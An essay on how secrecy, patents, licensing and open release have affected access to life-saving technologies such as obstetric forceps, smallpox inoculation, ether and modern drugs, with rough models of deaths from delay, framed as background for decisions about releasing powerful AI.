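# Open Release and Restricted Access for Life-Saving Technologies: The Historical Evidence and Decisions about Powerful AI

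## What can be withheld, and how withholding costs lives

The people who control a new life-saving technology can keep it secret, patent it, license it with conditions or let everyone use it. According to White's *The Obstetrical Forceps* (1878), the Chamberlens, a medical family in England, invented the obstetric forceps in the first half of the seventeenth century but hid the design from their colleagues, who generally learned of it only in the first half of the eighteenth. Volvo received a patent on the three-point seat belt in 1962 and, according to the blog Priceonomics, let any other carmaker use it. Companies that build powerful AI models now face a similar choice, complicated by the harm others could do with the technology.

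Open release means letting anyone use a technology without asking or paying, and disclosing enough for others to copy it. Restricted access covers every arrangement in which the technology's controller decides who may use it and on what terms. A controller can withhold four things, and the lack of any one of them may prevent someone from benefiting from the technology.

Written knowledge is what drawings, formulas and instructions can convey. Legal permission is the freedom to make, use or sell the technology without being sued. Know-how is practical skill that written instructions do not convey. The finished product or service can also be withheld, and it is all that most people want. A patient, for example, needs the vaccine but not the instructions for making it.

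Know-how is the hardest of these to picture, but a study of lasers illustrates it well. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how a new kind of high-pressure gas laser spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. The device was fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Much had been published about it by then, yet Collins met nobody who had got one working from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it, or taken on someone who had worked there. Collins later explained one reason to *Physics Today*. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long and its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) too high for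 the laser to work. Visitors had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, and they built one too.

Some of this was concealment, since several scientists admitted to Collins that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. But even a laboratory willing to share everything could not have done so, because it did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory tried to follow the equations and could not overcome the difficulties, while an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes with complete success.

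### Secrets, patents, licences and open release

| Arrangement | Written knowledge | Legal permission | Know-how | Finished product or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Hidden, with no end date | Open to anyone who works the method out honestly | Stays with the holder and its staff | On sale if the holder wishes |
| Patent | Public, as it stood at filing | The owner's alone until expiry | Mostly stays with the owner | Owner controls supply and price |
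| Voluntary licence | Public if patented; licensees may also receive secrets in confidence | Licensees have it, on conditions | Often part of the deal | Licensees can supply it within the terms |
| Open release | Public | Everyone has it | Spreads only if someone teaches it | Depends on someone making it and someone paying |

A trade secret is a method protected only by not being disclosed. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS) requires member countries to protect information that is secret, that is valuable because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. This protection covers theft and breaches of confidence, but it does not stop a rival from making the same discovery independently or from buying the product and working backwards from it.

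The leading American case on trade secrets shows how much time a secret can save. *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1974, involved a company called Harshaw that began research on synthetic crystals for radiation detectors in 1949. By 1966 it had spent over $1 million and could grow a crystal 17 inches across. Some of its employees left for Bicron, a competitor founded in August 1969, which had a 17-inch crystal by April 1970. The lower courts found that the former employees had taken secret processes with them, so Bicron's eight-month success reflects the combined value of secret instructions and experienced people. Harshaw had kept these processes secret while openly selling the crystals as a leading manufacturer.

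A patent is a bargain in which the inventor publishes an invention in return for a temporary right to exclude others from it. Under TRIPS, the applicant must describe the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. The owner can stop others from making, using, selling or importing a patented product until the patent expires, which must be at least twenty years after filing. *The Second Patent Bargain* (Morten 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's 2023 restatement of the bargain, in which inventors bring new technologies "into the public domain through disclosure" and get limited protection from competition. The public can therefore read about an invention years before it may freely use it.

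Patent owners can still keep some useful knowledge from the public. Lee (2024), in *New and Heightened Public–Private Quid Pro Quos*, points out that inventors file as early as they can, often on a rudimentary version, and that the required disclosure is largely fixed on that date. They can keep private whatever they later learn about making the invention in quantity. American law still requires applicants to describe the best method they know, but since 2011 a patent has remained valid even if they don't. Morten finds the same gap in patent extensions. Owners of American drug patents can get up to five extra years to make up for time spent on regulatory approval, and they disclose essentially nothing new in exchange, although the regulator already has their later data on safety and effectiveness.

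Covid-19 vaccines exposed the weakness. Manufacturers argued that suspending their patents would achieve little, because other firms would still lack the unpublished knowledge needed for production. Moderna had pledged in October 2020 not to enforce its vaccine patents during the pandemic (it later broke parts of this pledge), but it refused to publish its manufacturing knowledge. Lee calls the manufacturers' position a paradox, because they had supposedly already disclosed these inventions in their patents. The companies had an obvious interest in the argument, but Price, Rai and Minssen made much the same point in *Knowledge transfer for large scale vaccine manufacturing* while the vaccines were still in development.

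Under TRIPS, governments can issue a compulsory licence, which allows a patent to be used without the owner's consent, subject to conditions that include adequate payment. The licence covers only the patent. Aplin and Liddicoat, in *Discussion Paper on the Interplay between Patents and Trade Secrets* (2023), written for the UN's intellectual property agency, note that a firm with such a licence may still be unable to use the invention if other information needed to use it is secret.

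A voluntary licence is permission the owner chooses to give, usually with conditions on price, territory or quality. It may deliver more to a few firms than open release delivers to everybody. The Canadian laser-builders published papers and received visitors from all over the world, but the two firms that bought their patent rights also got engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy. Owners can license secrets as well, and the *Kewanee* court thought that owners would hoard their secrets without legal protection. Open release removes the legal obstacle and makes the instructions public, but somebody still has to learn the skill, build the factory and pay for the product.

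### Counting deaths from delay

The health benefit of a new drug depends on how quickly it reaches a country and how widely people there then adopt it, as Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, put it. Speed and breadth are also the two things a release decision can change, which suggests a rough way to count its cost:

**deaths from delay = yearly deaths the technology could address × share it prevents × coverage lost × years**

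Coverage is the share of people who could benefit from a technology that receive it. Coverage lost is the coverage that open release would have produced minus the actual coverage.

In a hypothetical example, a condition kills 10,000 people a year, and a technology prevents 40% of those deaths among the people who receive it. The inventor keeps it secret for 20 years, during which coverage is 5%. Open release would have brought coverage to 50%.

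10,000 × 0.40 × (0.50 − 0.05) × 20 = 36,000 deaths

Suppose few practitioners had the skill to use the device, or workshops could not make enough devices, so open release would have raised coverage only to 15%.

10,000 × 0.40 × (0.15 − 0.05) × 20 = 8,000 deaths

In both cases the same secret is kept for the same length of time. The other 28,000 people still die in the second case, but because of a shortage of skill or manufacturing that publication would not have fixed. Blaming secrecy for the larger figure assumes that everything else needed for 50% coverage was already in place.

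Real coverage also changes over time. If open release had raised it steadily from 5% to 50% over the 20 years, instead of at once, the average gap would be 22.5 percentage points and the toll 18,000 deaths. The first term should be the number of people who would die if nobody had the technology, because recorded deaths already leave out the people it saved. At 5% coverage the difference is slight (9,800 recorded deaths against 10,000), but at 50% only 8,000 deaths would be recorded.

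Coverage lost is the most difficult term in the formula because nobody can observe it. We can observe only a gap between two places or two periods. Lee reports that by September 2022, 72.5% of people in rich countries had been vaccinated against Covid-19 at least once, compared with 22.8% in low-income countries. We can't treat that gap of almost 50 points as the effect of patents, since even Lee, who wants patentees to disclose far more, says that numerous factors contributed to it.

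Coverage lost can be negative. Cockburn and colleagues find that drugs reached countries with long, strong patent protection sooner, apparently because firms have to spend money to enter each market and want to earn it back. The formula also leaves out any deaths that release would cause through misuse.

### What would have happened otherwise

Every figure above compares what happened with what would have happened under a different release decision. For the historical cases, this counterfactual needs an argument to support it, and that argument can go wrong in several ways.

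Someone else might have invented the same thing. The *Kewanee* majority relied on sociological studies suggesting that if one person had not made a discovery, another would have, probably fairly soon. In the worked example, a rival who appears after five years and immediately raises coverage to 50% reduces the deaths attributable to the secret from 36,000 to 9,000. If no one could have raised coverage above 15%, the number falls to 2,000.

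A general tendency towards simultaneous discovery is a poor guide to how soon others will discover any particular secret, because the delay varies so widely. The Canadian laboratory's lasers were under military classification for two years, yet a British and a French group were no more than six months behind it with the more sophisticated version, so secrecy can have delayed them very little on that design. The simpler version, which looks obvious in retrospect, seems not to have occurred to either group. Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat a Moscow group's measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, even though they knew of the result. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes this partly to missing know-how. The secret of the forceps stayed in one family for generations.

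An owner who patented a technology may well have kept it secret otherwise, rather than releasing it openly. The *Kewanee* majority called it a remote possibility that an inventor with a patentable invention would rely on secrecy. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who agreed only with the result, had no doubt that some inventors would, and suspected that Harshaw had. Marshall's view has held up better for methods of manufacture. Aplin and Liddicoat report that firms tend to prefer secrecy for new processes and patents for new products. They think medical machine learning may also move towards secrecy, because how much of it can be patented is uncertain. Comparing a patented process with free use by everyone may therefore assume an alternative that was never available.

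The technology in the example might never have been developed without the prospect of exclusive control. In that case, the right comparison is with zero coverage, and the inventor who reached only 5% of patients saved 4,000 lives over the 20 years (10,000 × 0.40 × 0.05 × 20). The evidence on whether inventors need that prospect is thin. Aplin and Liddicoat find little empirical proof that patents work as incentives, and expect the answer to vary by industry, with drug companies relying on patents heavily and software companies much less. Prizes, public grants and a head start in the market can also pay for invention.

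The case for withholding depends largely on who is deciding. When an owner already has the invention, the development money has been spent, and withholding the invention cannot help create it. A legislature setting rules for all future inventors has to consider the inventions that might be lost if the reward were weaker. An owner who hopes to use this invention to pay for the next one falls between these two cases.

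The cases people remember may not be representative. People tell the story of the forceps because the instrument worked and the secret eventually came out. Methods that died with their inventors, secrets that a rival made worthless within a year, and inventions given away freely that nobody took up are easily forgotten. Systematic evidence on secrecy is scarce because secrets are hidden, and Aplin and Liddicoat note that research on trade secrets lags behind research on patents for lack of data.

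The best remedy is to study every case of a kind, famous or not. Cockburn and colleagues tracked 642 new drugs across up to 76 countries between 1983 and 2002, and found that 45% of them reached ten countries or fewer within a decade. Countries choose their own patent laws, perhaps for reasons connected with how attractive they already are to drug companies, so one of their checks was to compare each country with itself before and after a change in its rules. But the sample included only drugs that a firm had put on sale somewhere, so the study doesn't cover treatments that their owners never brought to market.

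## Keeping the method secret: forceps, smallpox inoculation and ether

The Chamberlens' secret mattered because other surgeons had so little to offer. In seventeenth-century England, midwives managed births and sent for a surgeon only when the baby was stuck and they had given up hope of saving it. *Recovering the clinical history of the vectis* (Jenkins, 2019), a thesis on one of the family's other instruments, recounts a typical case. In 1646 Percival Willughby, who practised in Derby, reached Ann Frith after a long labour, found her baby dead and pulled it out with a crotchet, a sharp metal hook that usually went through the skull. A surgeon who arrived in time could try to turn a living baby inside the womb and draw it out by the feet, but after days of labour the head was often stuck too tightly in the pelvis for this.

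Forceps gave such a baby a chance of surviving. The operator slides a curved metal blade along each side of the head, locks the two blades together, and pulls or turns the head while the mother pushes.

### The Chamberlens

The Chamberlens came to England in 1569 as Protestant refugees from France. The surgeon William Chamberlen had two sons named Peter, and Jenkins thinks one of them probably invented the forceps, which would date the invention to before 1631, when the elder Peter died. Both brothers became known as men-midwives, and the elder attended Queen Anne, the wife of James I. The younger Peter's son, a physician known as Dr Peter, attended Queen Henrietta Maria at the birth of the future Charles II.

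Popular histories describe an elaborate routine for hiding the instruments, in which two people carried in a huge gilded box, the Chamberlens blindfolded the mother and sent the midwife out, and ringing bells covered the clink of metal. *The Male Midwives Called Peter and the Empty Box Trick*, by the history blogger Beach Combing (2017), found no reference to this story before 1950 and no trace of it in James Aveling's 1882 study of the family. The website Mamamia takes the details from a 1950 book, Harvey Graham's *Eternal Eve*. The story is probably an embellishment, since it surfaced more than two centuries after the events.

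A dispute in 1634 suggests a more mundane explanation: Dr Peter's colleagues knew that he used iron instruments but took them for the usual hooks, and few of them ever attended a birth where they might have learned otherwise. Dr Peter had asked the king to form London's midwives into a corporation, which would have required them to attend his lectures and to call him when a birth went wrong. Two midwives, Hester Shawe and Mrs Whipp, petitioned the College of Physicians against the plan on 28 August, according to History Today's *Doctor Chamberlen's Forceps*. The midwives argued that he was after money, and the physicians agreed that they had a just grievance. The physicians said that he knew no more than the humblest of their fellows, except perhaps in the use of iron instruments, which others handled "with as good success and dexterity as himself".

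The plan failed. If it had succeeded, more women in London might have had forceps deliveries, with the family keeping the secret and setting the price.

Dr Peter's son Hugh tried to sell the secret to the French crown in 1670. He asked for £10,000, according to Lindeboom's history of Dutch medicine, *Geschiedenis van de medische wetenschap in Nederland* (1972). François Mauriceau, the leading French man-midwife, tested Hugh by having him try to deliver the baby of a very short woman whose pelvis was severely narrowed by rickets. Hugh failed, and according to Phillips's *Men-Midwives of the past* (1935), the attempt ruptured her womb and killed her. The French did not buy the secret. Because Hugh would not show his method, they could judge it only by its results, and Mauriceau had picked a patient he believed nobody could deliver. The trial therefore showed very little about how well forceps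 would work in an ordinary obstructed labour.

Hugh took Mauriceau's textbook home and translated it. In his 1672 preface he told readers that his family could deliver these babies without hooks, and apologised for not explaining how. His father and two brothers also made their living from the method, he wrote, so "I cannot esteem it my own to dispose of". Phillips thought the family would never be forgiven, but Aveling, whom Beach Combing quotes, defended them because doctors of the time commonly kept remedies secret and thought no worse of one another for it. Lindeboom describes the same custom in the Netherlands. The custom explains why the profession didn't punish the family, although Hugh's apology suggests he expected some readers to object.

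The secret then spread by sale. Jenkins names buyers in Oxford, Middlesex, two Essex towns and France, and notes that Hugh seems to have avoided selling to men who would compete with each other. His son, another Hugh, sold the vectis to a practitioner in the City of London. The buyers hid where they had got the instruments, so any list of sales is partly a reconstruction. They all kept quiet until the last Chamberlen descendant in practice died in 1732. The next year one of the buyers, Edmund Chapman, wrote about the forceps in print. He had used them for about ten years and said that all the principal men of the profession knew them well. A picture appeared soon afterwards in a posthumous book of William Giffard's cases.

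The secret lasted less than the two centuries that some popular accounts give. From the elder Peter's death to Chapman's book is 102 years, and even if Peter invented the forceps when he moved to London in 1596, the total is 137. The family had also begun sharing the secret with outsiders by about 1700. The longer figure may come from a discovery in 1813, when a Mrs Codd found a box under the floor at Woodham Mortimer Hall in Essex. It held a Bible, some of Dr Peter's teeth and several of the family's instruments. According to a summary of the find in *Book Reviews* (1819), the house had stayed in the family until about 1715. The find settled who had invented the forceps, but readers of Giffard had been able to see what they looked like for eighty years.

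### Owners who could not use the instruments

James Douglas had the secret of the forceps by 1702 but could not make them work. In a case from that year, which Jenkins quotes, he tried for an hour to fasten them on a baby's head. The blades "were not made right", he wrote, and one of them bent straight. He had to leave the woman undelivered. Jenkins attributes the failure to a lack of skill and supervision, since the man who probably sold Douglas the instrument was in Holland.

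The vectis is a better test, because the family invented it too and it stayed secret fifty years longer than the forceps. It had a single curved blade, which the operator worked over one part of the baby's head. The man-midwife Thomas Denman first mentioned it in print in 1783 and described it fully in 1790, by which time he preferred it to forceps. Nineteenth-century practitioners agreed that it worked in skilled hands, but it had disappeared from practice by the early twentieth century.

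Jenkins traces this to teaching. Using the vectis took a subtle touch that a pupil learned best from one master, while a lecturer could reduce the use of the forceps to rules and teach them to a large class. When medical schools moved to large classes in the mid-nineteenth century, the forceps displaced the vectis. Giffard's notes show how hard a single blade was to manage. He first tried one half of his forceps, could not move the head, and succeeded only after he put in the other half.

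### The Amsterdam secret

A group of surgeons in Amsterdam kept a similar secret for at least as long as the English buyers did. Hendrik van Roonhuyse, who died in 1672, delivered babies with an instrument he guarded so closely that he worked under a blanket. Lindeboom suggests he may have learned of it on a journey through England. Others think Hugh Chamberlen sold it to Hendrik's son Rogier around 1694. But Jenkins considers the sale unproven, and the Dutch instrument looked very different from the ones from Woodham Mortimer.

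The Amsterdam group controlled its secret by contract. In a deed of 21 March 1709, Rogier and the anatomist Frederik Ruysch sold it to three men-midwives. The sellers kept the right to teach others, but the buyers could do so only with everyone's consent. One buyer could also pass his place to his son.

By the 1740s the secret had become a barrier to entering the profession. Jan Pieter Rathlauw failed Amsterdam's examination for men-midwives in 1746 and passed Utrecht's with honours shortly afterwards. When he asked why he had failed, the Amsterdam authorities told him he did not know the "principal means", and he responded by publishing the secret.

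Histories disagree about when the secret came out, but library records settle most of the disagreement. Jenkins gives 1743 and credits the French translator of William Smellie's treatise on midwifery, but Smellie did not publish the treatise until 1752. The first claimed disclosure is Rathlauw's *Het berugte geheim in de vroedkunde* of 1747. He relied on a sketch by someone who had lived in van Roonhuyse's house and had glimpsed the instrument fifty years earlier. Within the year, opponents called his disclosure wholly false in the title of a pamphlet, *Klaare bewyzen dat het Berugte geheim in de vroedkunde, van Rogier Roonhuysen*. The fuller title in van der Aa's *Biographisch woordenboek der Nederlanden* (1874) adds that Rathlauw's instrument was dangerous and mostly useless.

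The disclosure with the best provenance came in 1753, when two city physicians, Jacobus de Visscher and Hugo van de Poll, published *Het ondekt Roonhuisiaansch geheim, in de vroedkunde*. They got the secret from the estate of one of the 1709 buyers. Lindeboom's date of 1754 matches that of an enlarged edition, *Het Roonhuysiaansch geheim, in de vroedkunde ontdekt*, which included a defence of the book against its critics.

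The instrument turned out to be a flat, slightly curved metal bar. Readers still had to work out how to use it. Most assumed that the bar went behind the baby's head, but Lindeboom thinks the experts more likely slid it past the ear and under the jaw. Timing mattered too, and the instrument's owners sometimes left a labour for a while because it was too early to use it.

### Whether forceps lowered death rates

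London's annual death returns are the obvious place to check whether publication in 1733 quickly saved many mothers. In *Proportion of Deaths in Child-Bed to Births* (1811), a medical journal's correspondent writing as Obstetricus calculated that ratio for each decade.

| Decade | Births for each death in childbed |
|---|---|
| 1661–70 | 39 |
| 1691–1700 | 65 |
| 1721–30 | 73 |
| 1731–40 | 70 |
| 1741–50 | 74 |
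| 1751–60 | 81 |
| 1761–70 | 72 |
| 1771–80 | 92 |
| 1781–90 | 107 |
| 1791–1800 | 113 |

The death rate fell by almost half while the forceps were still secret, although the first decade includes the plague year of 1665. It barely changed for forty years after publication. The next real improvement began in the 1770s, but forceps probably didn't cause it, because practitioners were becoming more cautious about using them towards the end of the century. *The Forceps* (1869) blames this caution on Denman, who insisted that the baby's head must have rested low in the pelvis for six hours before anyone used forceps, even if contractions had stopped.

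These returns are crude and could easily fail to show a gain confined to the small share of labours that become obstructed. Better estimates can also miss deaths in these labours. According to *Medical provision and urban-rural differences in maternal mortality* (2018), historians of early periods link parish registers and count women who died within 60 days of a live birth. Without correction, that count leaves out women who died with their babies undelivered.

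Surgeons continued to destroy babies' heads to save mothers long after they could have read about forceps. *Forceps Delivery during the Last Fifty Years* recounts that Tyler Smith complained at the first meeting of the Obstetrical Society of London, in 1858, that British practitioners did this twice as often as the French and four times as often as the Germans. He wanted them to use forceps more.

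Others thought forceps did harm. *Report on the Progress of Practical Medicine*, which covers 1845–6, compares two practitioners. Hoffman, in Würzburg, used forceps in 20 of 637 labours, and 35% of those forceps cases ended in death. In one he tore apart the joints of the mother's pelvis. Ramsbotham, a British practitioner, used them once in 729 labours, and about 6% of his forceps cases ended in death. The two men were clearly treating different patients in different ways, so we can't infer from the gap what forceps did to either group. The figure of one mother dead in every twenty British forceps deliveries is hard to interpret for the same reason. Opponents of early use cited it as proof of danger, but *The Proper Mission of the Obstetric Forceps* replies that those women died because their doctors had waited too long.

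The best evidence that forceps reduced maternal deaths comes from Dublin's maternity hospital, where deaths fell steadily as staff used forceps earlier and more often, eventually in 232 of 6,053 births. But other changes at the hospital over the same years could also have lowered deaths. Infection was a major cause of death, and forceps could not prevent it. In 1897 *The Abuse of the Forceps* reported a professor's charge that doctors used forceps to save time and injured women by doing so, while deaths from childbed fever in England and Wales had not fallen. *Antiseptics leave the Clinic* (2021) reports that modern historians attribute the eventual fall in maternal deaths mainly to antiseptics, trained midwives and perhaps a weaker strain of streptococcus.

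Forceps helped some women. A country practitioner's register held by Warwickshire County Council records that in 1794 he easily delivered Anna Baker with forceps after she had been in labour for six days under the care of "an old woman". No one has proved that wider use of forceps lowered maternal mortality before antiseptics were introduced. Forceps more plausibly saved babies, since the older alternative killed them, but nobody seems to have measured this across a population.

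### An estimate of what the secret cost

The formula for deaths from delay can give a rough range for how many babies died because of the delay. This estimate leaves out mothers, because the evidence doesn't show whether forceps saved more of them than they killed. England had about five million people for much of the seventeenth century, and perhaps 160,000 births a year.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
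|---|---|---|---|
| Births in which the head sticks and the baby would die | 0.14% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Share of those babies that forceps would save | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Coverage lost through secrecy | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Years of delay | 60 | 100 | 130 |
| **Babies lost in England** | **about 130** | **2,000** | **about 29,000** |

The lowest share of births is Ramsbotham's rate of forceps use. The highest is loosely based on the diary of Catharina Schrader, a Frisian midwife, which Lindeboom summarises. She attended about 4,000 births between 1693 and 1745, nearly all before the Dutch disclosures, and lost 2.2% of the babies from all causes, including many babies that forceps could not have helped. The shortest delay assumes that somebody else would have invented and published forceps within 60 years. That may be optimistic, but the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn brought a forceps of his own to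 the Paris academy in 1723, ten years before Chapman's book.

Coverage matters most, and the best guide to it is what happened after 1733. The Science Museum Group notes that forceps were common knowledge by the 1730s but slow to come into wide use. Men-midwives took over births in well-to-do households only after about 1750, according to a review of Adrian Wilson's *The Making of Man-midwifery* (1995). Anna Baker's six days came sixty years after publication. If forceps had been released earlier, even fewer men would have had experience of childbirth. Most people also lived in villages, and families dreaded sending for a surgeon. Coverage near 5% therefore seems more likely than 20%, and would put the English toll at a few thousand at most.

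Beach Combing's guess is several tens of thousands of babies. Reaching that figure requires setting nearly every assumption at its highest value or counting a wider area. A printed book would have reached France, which had about four times England's population. Adding France at the same rates would raise the middle estimate to around 10,000.

### The Suttons and Jenner

The Suttons of Suffolk tried to keep their method of smallpox inoculation secret while treating as many people as they could. Inoculation meant deliberately infecting a healthy person with smallpox through the skin, which usually caused a much milder illness than catching it naturally and left the person immune. By the mid-eighteenth century, English practitioners were cutting deeply and weakening their patients with weeks of bleeding and purges beforehand. Robert Sutton, a surgeon, and his sons made a tiny shallow puncture,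 shortened the preparation and sent patients out into the fresh air. They also gave patients secret medicines, which they presented as central to the method.

Robert Sutton's son Daniel began inoculating in Essex in the early 1760s, and the family sold partnerships to practitioners elsewhere, who paid for a territory and a supply of the medicines. Their publicist, the clergyman Robert Houlton, claimed in 1768 that the Suttons and their partners had inoculated 55,000 people and lost six. He had reason to exaggerate, but even a much higher death rate would have been below that of natural smallpox, which killed about one patient in six.

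Rivals soon caught up. Thousands of patients could describe their treatment, and the part that probably mattered most was a scratch on their arms. Thomas Dimsdale, a physician in Hertford, published a very similar technique in *The Present Method of Inoculating for the Small-Pox* in 1767 and inoculated Catherine the Great the following year. Local surgeons and apothecaries also adopted the simpler method. Little of Daniel Sutton's system was still secret when he explained it in *The Inoculator* in 1796.

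Edward Jenner gave a boy cowpox in May 1796, tested him with smallpox that July, and published the procedure in 1798 in a short book that anyone could follow. By 1801 he estimated that at least 100,000 people in Britain had been vaccinated. Parliament gave him £10,000 in 1802 and another £20,000 in 1807. Witnesses before the first grant said he could have made a fortune by keeping the method secret, but he would have struggled to do so. Dairy workers already believed that cowpox protected them from smallpox, and a Dorset farmer, Benjamin Jesty, had given it to his family in 1774.

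Jenner's method reached more people in three years than the Suttons claimed in about eight. Openness was only part of the reason. Vaccination was safer than inoculation, and vaccinated people, unlike inoculated people, could not start a smallpox outbreak. Jenner's audience had also been inoculating with a light scratch for thirty years, thanks partly to the Suttons. Doctors needed cowpox as well as instructions, and it appeared in herds only occasionally, so Jenner had to post samples to them. Some of the early London supply was contaminated with smallpox at the hospital that distributed it.

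### Morton's ether

William Morton, a Boston dentist, kept the composition of his anaesthetic secret for about three weeks. On 16 October 1846 he used it at Massachusetts General Hospital to put a patient to sleep while the surgeon John Collins Warren operated on a tumour in the patient's neck. Morton called the preparation Letheon, but it was ordinary ether, which any chemist could supply, with additives to disguise the colour and smell.

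Some of those present recognised the ether by its smell. The hospital's surgeons objected to using a secret remedy, and in early November they refused to use it for a leg amputation until Morton told them what it was, which he did. He received his patent on 12 November, and six days later the surgeon Henry Bigelow described the operations in a Boston medical journal. The news crossed the Atlantic by steamer, and before Christmas Robert Liston had amputated a leg under ether in London.

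Morton spent years trying to collect on the patent. Most surgeons ignored it, and a federal court in New York held it invalid in 1862. His attempt at secrecy delayed the use of ether far less than the silence of Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia who operated with ether in March 1842. Long was not trying to sell a secret, but he published nothing until 1849, and surgeons elsewhere kept operating on conscious patients for the four and a half years before Morton's demonstration.

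### When secrets last

These cases differ in how many people knew the method and how easily an outsider could work it out. Suppose that *n* people know a secret and that each has a small chance *p* of disclosing it in any year. Outsiders have a chance *q* of finding it for themselves, by watching, by analysing the product or by inventing the same thing. If those chances are small, independent and constant, then:

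**expected life of the secret in years ≈ 1 ÷ (n × p + q)**

If five people know a secret, each has a 0.2% chance a year of revealing it, and outsiders have a 0.5% chance a year of discovering it, the secret will last about 67 years on average. These numbers are made up but reasonable. If 60 people know the secret, the average falls to 8 years. If only five know but expert rivals are watching, so that the outsiders' yearly chance of discovery, *q*, rises to 50%, it falls to about two years.

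The Chamberlens found it easier to keep their forceps secret because a handful of relatives could do all the work and custom kept other medical men out of the room. They sold their services at deliveries without sharing the forceps, much as the developer of a hosted AI model sells its output without handing over the model. Secrecy was harder for the Suttons, who needed dozens of partners and thousands of patients, and for Morton, who demonstrated his method in front of surgeons who knew the smell of ether.

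The owner of a secret method partly controls how many people know it, but keeping that number small leaves more patients untreated. Treating more of them requires training more practitioners, each of whom may talk. The Chamberlens kept their forceps secret for a century partly because so few women ever benefited from them. A man with forceps could attend only one birth at a time, but a hosted service can avoid this trade-off if one supplier can serve everyone.

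The chance of disclosure also depends on what each person stands to gain. A buyer who had paid for a territory lost money if his neighbours learned the method, so he had good reason to keep it secret. Amsterdam's examiners gave Rathlauw a reason to disclose it when they shut him out. If very few people know a method, they may also all die or retire without passing it on. When the Chamberlens gave up Woodham Mortimer Hall around 1715, they left the instruments under the floor, and nobody found them for almost a hundred years.

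## Exclusive patents: prices, launches and refusals to license

Surgeons could ignore William Morton's patent on ether, but modern drug patents are easier to enforce. A company that wants to sell a copy needs a factory and a regulator's approval, and the patent owner can sue it before sales begin. The owner can also refuse to license the patent, and so controls the price and which countries the drug is sold in.

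An exclusive seller can charge more than competing sellers could, so fewer people can afford the drug. But someone has to pay to launch the drug in each country, including the cost of running any trials the regulator requires, setting up distribution, telling doctors about the drug and persuading insurers to cover it. Much of this spending also helps later sellers. Regulators in America and Europe, for example, let a generic company (one that sells copies of other firms' drugs) rely on the first seller's trial results. Kyle and Qian (2017) point out in *Intellectual Property Rights and Access to Innovation* that the first seller may then never recover what it spent, unless the regulator makes generic companies wait.

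Suppose it costs $4 million to launch a drug in a country. A company with no competitors would earn $1 million a year there, while a company with several would only cover its production costs. The launch is worthwhile with ten years of exclusivity but not with three. With no exclusivity, no company has a commercial reason to launch first, so patients can't buy the drug even though any company is allowed to sell it.

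### How patents affect drug launches

Cockburn and colleagues built this reasoning into a model of when a company launches a drug in a given country. Market conditions there vary unpredictably, though good or bad conditions tend to persist. The company launches once it expects its profits over the rest of the patent's life to cover the cost of entry. As the patent runs down, conditions must be increasingly good to cover that cost, so a drug that isn't launched early becomes less and less likely to be launched at all.

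The launch records of their 642 drugs fit that prediction. The study counted a drug as launched in a country when its active ingredient first went on sale there, whether as the original or a generic copy. If each drug in each country counts as one possible launch, companies had made only 41% of those launches ten years after the drugs' first sale anywhere. Lovastatin, a best-selling cholesterol drug, reached Egypt in 1999, twelve years after its American approval.

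The main result concerns product patents, which cover the drug molecule itself. A process patent covers only one way of making the molecule, so a rival who finds another way can sell the same drug. Launch lag is the time between a drug's first sale anywhere and its first sale in a given country. In the simplest analysis, product patents of 18 years or more cut this lag by about 42% compared with having no product patents (a difference in logarithms of about 0.55). Product patents of 12 years or less had no clear effect. Drugs take about ten years to get from patent application to approval, so these patents had almost expired before sales began.

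Strict price controls lengthened the launch lag by about 25%, while mild ones made no detectable difference. Danzon, Wang and Wang (2003), in *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs*, explain why a company might stay out of a country rather than accept a low price. Other governments may use that price as a benchmark, and traders may buy the drug cheaply and resell it elsewhere. Their study of 85 drugs in 25 markets also found that companies launched drugs later where they expected lower prices.

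Some policies sped up launches without giving anyone a monopoly. Launch lags were 31% shorter in countries that had adopted the World Health Organization's list of essential drugs, and another 16% shorter in those with a national list of drugs that the public health system would supply. These countries may also have had better health systems, although the authors tried to allow for that.

Cockburn and colleagues also estimated how many years it would take for a quarter of new drugs to go on sale under different laws. These figures come from a fuller analysis that accounts for health spending, inequality, the age of the population and the quality of government. For the figures in brackets, they tried to correct for the fact that countries choose their own laws.

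| Policy | All countries | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patents or price controls | 4.6 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| Long product patents only | 3.2 (1.4) | 6.1 (2.7) | 1.8 (0.8) |
| Strict price controls only | 6.0 (10.3) | 11.4 (19.8) | 3.4 (5.8) |

The uncorrected estimates imply that a country with both long product patents and strict price controls would wait 4.1 years for a launch, so the controls would cancel most of the patents' benefit.

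### Correcting for countries' choices

Profitable markets may attract both strong patent laws and early launches, which would make patents look more effective than they are. To allow for this, the authors compared each country with itself over time, and the estimated effect of long product patents grew. But the same comparison implied that long process patents delayed launches, which is hard to explain with their model. They suspected that other conditions had changed within countries at the same time as the laws.

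They then used instrumental variables, which are features of a country that influence its patent law and are assumed to affect drug launches only through that law. The main ones were how hard the political system makes it to change policy and whether the government leans left or right. If countries whose politics favour strong patents also get drugs sooner, the patents are probably responsible. This method produced the larger effects in brackets.

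The assumption is hard to accept in full, because a government that favours business might also cut tariffs or approve drugs faster, and either would speed up launches by itself. A second version added each country's legal tradition and mix of languages and ethnic groups. Kyle and Qian object that such features tend to be correlated with a country's wealth and don't vary over time. We can therefore be more confident that long patents speed up launches than about the size of the effect.

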